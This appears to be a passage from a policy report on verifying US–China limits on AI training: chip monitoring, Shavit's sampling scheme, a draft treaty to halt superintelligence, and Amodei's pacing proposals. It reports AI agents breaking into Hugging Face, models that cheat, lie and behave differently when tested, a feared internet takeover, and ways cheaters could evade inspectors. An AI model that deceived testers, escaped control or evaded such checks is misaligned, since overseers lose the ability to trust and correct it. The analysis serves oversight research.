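The worked example treats the two countries as equals, but a pause would probably suit the leader better than the follower. If restraint froze China in second place and was worth only 2 to Beijing, then 3*q* + *c* would have to reach 2 instead of 1. With *c* at 0.4, the United States would need a 53% chance of catching China cheating, up from 20%. The United States could lower the required chance by offering China something in return, and what each side could offer depends on its bargaining position. Abraham and colleagues also assume equal countries, and concede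 that the second to reach AGI might benefit from the first one's work.

The governments may also disagree about *c*. If Washington put it at 1.5 and Beijing at 0.4, Washington would have no reason to break mutual restraint, but Beijing would keep to it only if it faced a real chance of being caught. Inspections would then matter more in China than in the United States, and Beijing would hardly accept an arrangement that treated it as more likely to cheat. The positions could just as easily be reversed. Chinese officials in 2024 and President Trump in 2026 both dismissed the gravest fears about AI. A government can also understate its fear to get better terms.

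Some governments may care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses alone immediately becomes less secure, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. Leaders who think this way may give *c* little weight even if they accept the scientists' estimate of it.

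In the example, a country always responds when it catches its rival cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it, which is consistent with this argument, though American officials also spent part of that time trying to bring Russia back into compliance. A slow response weakens even good monitoring. If inspectors caught 60% of violations but the government responded to only half of those in time, the effective value of *q* would be 0.3, which is too low to deter a rival that saw no risk of catastrophe.

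Inspectors can also accuse an innocent country. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, since a government gains less from complying if it may be punished anyway. This could be a serious problem for AI, because a large commercial computing job might look like a forbidden training run. Governments would need time to investigate before they responded, but a longer investigation would also give a country that was cheating more time to get ahead.

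The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. A company might break a limit without its government's knowledge, and a government that found out might have to choose between admitting the violation and hiding it. Even an honest government could give inspectors a false account, because the company itself might not know what happened. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

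## Checking limits on AI training through chips and data centres

Inspectors checking a limit on AI training need something they can measure without examining the model itself, because governments tend to refuse inspections that expose their secrets. Most proposals would have them measure compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, compares the resources that go into a large model. Training data and algorithms are hard to track because they fit on a few disks, as are electricity and water because they have many other uses. High-end AI chips are easier to track because they are more specialised and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment.

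Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that worked at the precision needed to make such chips. Governments could therefore monitor production at these factories and keep a register of who owns each chip.

The number of chips a developer needs depends on how long it is willing to wait. Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which California's law on frontier models applies. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic rate. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the length of the run in days is

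10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

The training run takes about 289 days with 10,000 chips and about 29 days with 100,000. A developer can finish sooner by using more chips, but a larger collection is easier to notice. Using fewer chips makes the run longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it.

### Shavit's scheme: record, sample and recheck

Much of the later work builds on Shavit's three-step design, which would let inspectors find out, without seeing a chip owner's models or data, whether the owner had broken a rule on training.

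The chips first record what they are doing. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next recording was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The owner stores the copy, and the firmware computes a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the owner altered the copy. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash.

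Inspectors then pick chips at random from the register. They read the stored hashes, look for signs of tampering and check the serial number in case the owner has secretly sold the chip. An owner who doesn't want foreigners in a data centre could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and a check on any of those chips always reveals it. The probability that *n* random checks find at least one is

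1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of an owner's chips took part in a training run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of checking at least one that was involved. That chance is almost the same whether the owner has 50,000 chips or a million, provided the share is still 1%. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so inspectors have to check more chips to find it.

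Shavit's own formula also allows for chips that took part but happened not to record anything. In his main example, each chip records once every ten days on average, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting a run within a month of its end. For a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they need about 60 checks a year if the owner has 100,000 chips and about 6,000 if it has ten million. For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, those numbers rise to about 24,000 and 2.4 million. The scheme is therefore practical only for very large runs.

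Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The estimate assumes a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. If the world's total computing power doubled, the number of inspectors needed would also double.

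Inspectors can learn little from one chip's hash alone, so the last step is to recheck the training run that produced it. The owner must keep a record of each run, including the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the run, repeat the training from one intermediate version to the next, and check whether the resulting weights are roughly the same. An exact match is unlikely because chips introduce small random differences. The inspectors do this on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips secured by both sides and disconnected from the outside world. They can then test whether the run broke a rule, for example by using too much compute or forbidden data.

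The scheme is most vulnerable to false records. An owner might report one long run as several short ones, each below the limit. Shavit would require every run to start from random numbers produced by a known method, so that inspectors could tell if a supposedly new run had started from a partly trained model. However, no one had proved that the tests would catch every false record that a government with ample resources could construct. Researchers had already defeated the original version of the rechecking method. Inspectors could make cheating riskier, but not impossible, by keeping some of their tests secret.

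Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Until someone solves that problem, owners would have to exempt some chips from recording, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. Inspectors also could not vouch for many of the chips already sold, because they lack the necessary security features.

### Six layers of checks

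Baker and colleagues, who drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, extend monitoring from training to the large-scale use of finished models, meaning use that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the owner did the computing work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and that there were no undeclared data centres.

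A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the government will build the data centre.

The proposal answers this with six layers of checks. Each layer, once fully developed, could cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | What inspectors learn | What they must rely on | Readiness |
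|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data each chip used | The chip's designer and factory, and its resistance to tampering | Partial versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | A sample of the data that passes between chips or servers | Taps that both sides have examined | Needs new hardware and better analysis |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Sealed sensors and a trusted cluster | Basic meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
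| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Employees who can speak safely | Could start quickly |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and admissions | Staff who cannot all lie convincingly | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Each government's own agencies | Already in use |

Security features in the chips would give inspectors the most precise information about training. A chip could be designed to start only with approved firmware, which could then issue a signed certificate of the code and data that produced each model. But such features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own security technologies and AMD's. Engineers often cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing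 four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Chips could also be designed to stop working without regular permission from the inspectors. Chips in secret data centres would soon become useless, but the inspectors would also hold a kill switch, which is what Pakistan feared American nuclear locks contained. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A milder version would let the owner grant the permissions while the inspectors only observed.

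Network taps are separate devices, so inspectors do not have to trust the AI chips. A tap on one server's connections could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample. Taps on individual chips would miss less, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine to fit them. If the traffic was encrypted, the owner would also have to share the keys. Even then, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove from a sample of traffic that the chips did only what the owner declared.

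Sensors pose a different problem, because it is hard to infer the number of operations a chip has performed from its power use. Inspectors could instead compare the work an owner declares with the work its chips could have done. For example, a laboratory might run 10,000 H100s for 30 days and declare 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If chips used efficiently reach 40% of their maximum speed, these could have done about 10.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is roughly an eighth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, enough for a sizeable secret project. But the laboratory may have hidden nothing and simply run its chips at 31% of their maximum speed.

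Inspectors could narrow this uncertainty by taking detailed power readings, since different computing jobs draw power in different patterns, or by helping the laboratory run its chips more efficiently. If doubts remained, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate, and only later demand closer monitoring or a temporary halt to the data centre's operations.

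The layers that depend on people need the least new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a forbidden project of that size would be hard to hide from the staff. Baker and colleagues propose that employees visit an office that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. There, each employee could read the parts of the employer's declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The programme could also offer rewards or asylum. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what inspectors could ask.

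People might reveal something in interviews without meaning to. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's cooperation. Smaller countries could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

Several imperfect layers together can be much more likely to catch a violation than any one alone. If three layers each have an independent 25% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. That is slightly above the 53% that the United States needed in the earlier example of a pause that suited China less well. However, the layers may not be independent, because a small, carefully guarded project would be harder for both whistleblowers and spies to expose.

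### Who trusts which device, and with which secrets

An owner may fear that a foreign sensor will spy on its data centre or sabotage it, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has altered the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, published design, perhaps one they develop together. The owner could scan every device, take a random sample apart and keep all of them off the internet. The inspectors could seal the devices and check the seals later.

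In a trusted cluster, the inspectors would supply and operate the chips so that they could rely on the results. The owner would guard the room, search people as they left and block radio signals so that nobody could take the model out. If the cluster released only a "pass" or a "fail", the output would be far too small to contain the model's weights.

Confidential Computing is meant to do something similar inside a chip. The parties encrypt their data and agree on a program, which they can inspect beforehand, and the hardware is supposed to run that program without showing the data to anyone. UK AISI has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. The method could in principle also keep the inspectors' questions secret, which would be useful to American officials, who classify their test for dangerous cyber models.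 But each side would still need to trust the hardware.

Simple pass-or-fail tests may miss things their programmers did not foresee. A human inspector could follow up on a suspicious result, but would then learn more of the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, since inspectors could erase an agent's memory afterwards. It is unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

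Some rules would need far less access. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, treats locating chips and checking what they do as separate tasks. A limit on how many AI chips each country may own would require only locating them. Neither government would have to disclose anything about its models, though each would reveal the size and location of its data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases to each other.

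### How much of this exists

Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no research. In 2024, funders had granted $4.1 million, about the price of 140 H100s, for work on devices that could enforce rules on AI chips. The funders expected to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related hardware in 2025. Commercial security research was of limited help because it usually depends on trusting at least the chip's designer or the data centre's operator, whereas a government might direct both to deceive the inspectors.

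The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was more optimistic. One of its schemes would install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres. It would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyse the results in private. According to the Oxford Martin School, checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Small devices such as AI-enabled weapons are harder to check, mainly for political reasons.

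*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) refines part of these designs. It proposes moving the tap from inside the data centre to its connection with the outside world. Inspectors would record the time and hash of everything that entered or left, and could later ask the owner to show that its declared work accounted for all of it. This avoids having to fit taps to individual chips, which is difficult, and inspectors would not need to keep the data itself. They would still need other ways to decide whether the declared work obeyed the rules and to ensure that nobody carried data in or out on a drive.

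The evidence for simple power monitoring is weaker than its frequent appearance in proposals suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accepts that electricity use can reveal a large group of AI chips and roughly how many operations they have done. But a climate simulation or a financial model can draw power in much the same way as AI training, and no published study had measured how often power readings would lead to a false accusation.

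Location checks could rely on inspections or on the chips themselves. A server in a known place could send a chip a request that can only be answered using the chip's secret key, and time the round trip. Signals cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine, so it needs the same secure hardware that AI chips still lack. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

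### Secret data centres and scattered training

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that the largest data centres are too big to hide from satellites and power-grid monitoring, but training spread over many smaller sites could weaken rules based on the size of a single site. Rahman recommends tracking chips, examining company accounts, encouraging whistleblowers and setting stricter rules on when owners must register groups of chips.

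Some researchers have suggested that a government might hide data centres under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that nobody had seriously investigated whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them, and that it was unclear whether they could be built at the scale frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues reply that few companies have experience with such construction, so a government that hired one would increase the number of people who could report the project.

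Their more general answer is to track the chips. If inspectors can trace each chip from the factory to its destruction, a secret data centre has to contain chips that are missing from the register, even if it is underwater or divided among a hundred warehouses. This works best for future production, because inspectors would have to track down many of the chips that already exist. By one estimate, Nvidia was due to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The method would not detect training on ordinary consumer computers, though Baker and colleagues expect that such a project would need many accomplices.

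Involving many people in a violation may not guarantee a leak. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff and still kept its scale secret for years. Its employees had no protected office where they could talk to foreign inspectors, but even with such an office, a government determined to cheat could choose loyal staff, tell each of them little and keep them under surveillance. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues expect that some humans would remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres, but there would be fewer engineers who understood what the model was for.

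### Better algorithms and gains after training

A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips could do in 36 days instead of 289. Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to watch many more companies and smaller groups of chips. Their work would increase quickly, according to Shavit's figures.

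Baker and colleagues concede that monitoring probably cannot keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see it as a way for governments to track the most advanced AI systems, learn about new dangers and prepare defences before the same ability becomes cheap to develop. If the preparations needed more time, governments could also restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments on new algorithms, though this would hinder useful research considerably. This is a reasonable defence of monitoring for dangers such as automated hacking, which better-protected networks can reduce. It is less convincing for loss of control, unless researchers use the extra time to learn how to control advanced systems.

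Developers can also improve a model after its main training by training it further on a narrower task, giving it tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Shavit's scheme does not cover small amounts of further training, or the use of a model that someone has already copied. Once the weights of a forbidden model are in circulation, people can run it on consumer hardware that inspectors do not check. The scheme therefore offers little protection against the misuse of open-weight models.

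The six-layer proposal closes part of this gap because it also covers the large-scale use of models. Inspectors could retest a model at intervals and notice if a company used thousands of chips to improve it or to run many agents. A small group using a dangerous model on a few machines would probably fall within the sensors' margin of error. Taps and secure chips might in principle detect such use, but only on monitored machines.

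Even if inspectors can measure compute accurately, a model could stay under the limit and still be dangerous because of better data or further training. Limits based on tests of the finished model would track the danger more closely, but they depend on good tests, and some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

### Chips from the other side's factories

Secure chips are least convincing when the inspected country makes them. American inspectors at a Chinese data centre that used Huawei chips would have to ask whether Huawei had built in a way to falsify the records. Chinese inspectors would face the same problem with Nvidia chips in Texas. American inspectors might trust Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, but the Chinese owner would worry about a kill switch or hidden spying.

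Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time and examine each layer under a microscope to compare it with the published design. This can reveal whether the factory altered the chip. If the inspectors also distrust the designer, they must check the design itself for hidden functions, which would require the designer to disclose valuable trade secrets. A designer might also understate a chip's speed to give its owner spare capacity for secret work. Inspectors could look for this by testing the chip against a familiar one.

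Baker and colleagues think separate taps and sensors would suit such cases better, because inspectors can choose who supplies the devices and replace them if they find a flaw. These devices would be less precise, since they can only infer what happens inside the chip. Tracking who owns chips would also require access to Chinese chip factories. Shavit suggests monitoring sales of the specialised machines that print circuits onto silicon, which could expose a secret factory as long as it depended on foreign suppliers. If China built such machines itself, inspectors would need its cooperation or successful spying to know how many chips existed.

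## A draft treaty against superintelligence and milder plans to slow down

The United States and China have to agree on a limit to AI development before they can monitor it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that sets such a limit. The four researchers, who work at MIRI, want the two countries to lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. In 2026, employees of the main American AI companies and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed milder plans under which development would continue but might slow down.

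### The case for a halt

Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that pursues goals nobody intended. Developers cannot yet tell from a model's weights how it will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit the weights to give it a chosen goal. Today's models cheat on tasks and lie to users, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues conclude that companies are not on course to control a superintelligence by the time they can build one.

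This conclusion extrapolates from weak models to much stronger ones, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how hard the problem is. They argue that even a moderate risk is enough to justify strict precautions. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, though this figure summarizes opinions and is not a measurement. The nuclear industry already takes such precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

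Supporters of the draft treaty want to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. They also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training.

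### Why Washington and Beijing would lead

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to cover the whole world, and they think only these two countries together have the influence to achieve that.

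The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council would act by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body that kept the registers, coordinated inspections and proposed changes to the limits. In an emergency the head could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

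Consensus protects both countries from being outvoted, but it weakens the inspections. The council would approve "challenge inspections", which are visits to a site where another member suspects cheating. Under the draft, either country could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, whose work the draft explicitly protects.

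Other countries would gain access to AI chips and computing by joining, and might face sanctions if they refused. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and admits international inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

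### What developers could still train

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for that before training a model, the treaty would limit the compute used in training instead.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve it |
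| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would start well below the current frontier. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the limit allows, and California's law on frontier models applies only to training runs a hundred times larger than the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could go on using these models, but no company could train new ones that large. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

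For runs in the middle band, the developer would have to give the technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would check on site that the run used only methods on an approved list, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission for the run. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

These checks would cover even small training runs, because 10²² FLOP is low by current standards. If an American intelligence agency wanted to train a modest model on classified reports, Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run, and the technical body could examine the reports under supervision. The draft provides for access logs and protection against copying, but many governments would refuse to let a rival read such material even once. They would probably demand a military exemption, which would leave a place to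 hide a forbidden project.

### Gathering the chips

The treaty would require each country to place every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared data centre within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Inspectors could then check how the owner used the chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

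Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and whistleblower reports. Scher and colleagues expect them to find a site with 100,000 chips easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The 16-chip limit would therefore depend heavily on owners obeying it.

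Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a group of that size, working efficiently, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Two years is long enough to discourage most people from training a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. But the limit on further training of an existing model is ten times lower, so the same 16 chips could reach it in 73 days. The rule would therefore protect better against new models than against improvements to powerful models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit might have to fall to eight, which would double the time to 146 days.

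Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. The council could also cap yearly production, which would partly address Gan's worry that a pause becomes harder to police as countries install more chips.

### Restricting research

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's compute limits, as they would any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match the ability of today's 10²⁶ FLOP model without breaking the treaty after a little over four years, and could do so without being monitored after a little over eight years.

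A single discovery can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery might give governments no time to adjust the limits.

The draft would therefore ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Work on narrow, safe applications could continue. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

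### Violators, outsiders and the staged start

Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. Those countries might still rent computing power from members, under monitoring. If a country tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. The draft includes a process for settling disputes, meant to minimize such action.

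The halt would have no fixed end date. Possible conditions for lifting it include a multi-year record of solving AI control problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project that the whole world could monitor.

Governments could accept all of this in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, as countries have often done in arms control. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would fit the first stage, although neither government has presented it as a step towards limits. Members could also gather the chips in stages, for example by declaring the largest data centres within ten days and the next largest within another 30, but owners of smaller sites would then have longer to hide them.

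Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but they admit that starting slowly would leave time for advances in AI or in development methods to weaken it. Developers already improve some models by letting them work longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover. If a model could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to restrict what people did with existing models, which would require more intrusive checks. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI systems were beginning to do this work across the industry. If he is right, the treaty, which was designed around the technology of 2025, may already need stronger controls than its text contains.

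### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, is a much more modest request. More than 1,200 people who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want to be able to slow AI down if this ever becomes necessary. People who think the danger is still distant could sign the letter, which may help explain the number of signatures.

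OpenAI supported the letter and expects that the world will need to pace AI at some point. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi defends the timing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

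Researchers at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave the letter qualified support. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or endanger people. If pacing became necessary, they would set thresholds for automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computers from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading existing AI more widely. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the drawbacks, but they want the United States to develop verification technology now, because countries that distrust each other could not make an agreement without it.

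### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked companies to begin slowing down. He worried that AI had started to speed up its own development, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective". In his judgement, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, though the essay does not derive that timeframe.

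He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much like the access an employee has, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

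Amodei says he does not want a halt. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time, unlike current ones, were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling agents. He expects that researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability. He wants them to spend that time learning from a series of improving models, but Scher and colleagues think that each improvement brings the world closer to a model nobody can control.

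The first two steps cannot provide that much time unless China slows down too or the American lead grows. If American companies delay their progress by more than their lead, Chinese companies overtake them. With a lead of four to nine months, the longest safe delay on Amodei's terms would be the same length, whether the companies took it in one pause or spread it over several years. The safe delay could be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, because Chinese laboratories would then slow down as well.

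The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to use chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft to keep China from pulling ahead. In an interview, he called a Chinese refusal to slow down the hardest dilemma in his plan. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also outlined an American law with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

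### What each plan asks of China

| Plan | Pace of AI development | What it asks of China | Monitoring it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | No new models above the limit, perhaps for decades | Stop, open its data centres and chip factories, and help to enforce the treaty | Chip registers, inspectors in data centres and checks on researchers |
| Employees' letter | No change yet | Nothing directly, though an international effort would achieve little without China | The effort would develop it |
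| Essays by Amodei | Slower, without a halt | Coordinate on safety while American chip controls continue | Evaluators inside companies and some way to verify Chinese compliance |

The milder limit may be no easier to check. Inspectors can enforce a ban on large training runs partly by counting chips and measuring how much computing those chips do. To enforce a speed limit on automated research, they would have to know how much of a laboratory's research was automated and how fast its models were improving. That requires something like the access Amodei offers to evaluators. An American company might open its offices to METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it would hardly admit Chinese officials on the same terms, and Beijing would have no obvious reason to trust METR's findings. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security could therefore be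 worse for pacing than for a halt.

Some supporters would slow down first and work out verification later. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, says a slowdown would give time to develop checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous abilities and shared monitoring of incidents. Laboratories would first make voluntary promises to each other, and binding rules would follow. This avoids waiting years for perfect verification devices, but each country would have to hold back before it could tell whether the other was doing so.

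### How the two governments responded

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 13 September, the day after it appeared. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said that he wanted to keep the American lead, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) (roughly, "The 'AI cold war'"). "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters. But later that month he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that supports steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, as Amodei noted.

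Beijing objected to the motives behind the proposal. The Chinese foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach to AI and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, does not quote the full post. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back through technological barriers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open models.

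These statements reject a slowdown on American terms, with chip controls attached, but do not show how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute in Washington, had urged both governments to find out by raising the subject in the September dialogue, along with urgent safety concerns and shared research. Neither government mentioned pacing in its summary of the summit.

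Amodei's wording probably made a favourable response less likely. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that Amodei called China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while inviting it to negotiate. Falcucci would emphasise what both countries could lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did over missiles. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter. If a brief Chinese lead would be tolerable, American companies could accept a delay longer than four to nine months.

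### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger, and want a text ready when it does. Events in 2026 support them only in part. Many AI developers now say publicly that development may have to slow down, but Amodei, one of the most alarmed, still opposes a halt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that even a slowdown is unattainable. It quotes Anthropic's own conditions, which require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and each verify that the others have stopped.

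The ban on research is the hardest part to check, because a new algorithm may need only a few people and some small experiments, while a training run needs a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues reply that few people have the skills and that interviews and whistleblowers would expose many projects. They add that a secret discovery is of limited use until someone trains a large model with it, and that inspectors would look for unapproved methods in every monitored run. These replies are weaker if AI agents can do the research, because agents would not act as whistleblowers. The ban could also obstruct safety work, because studies of how models work internally have sometimes led to more efficient designs.

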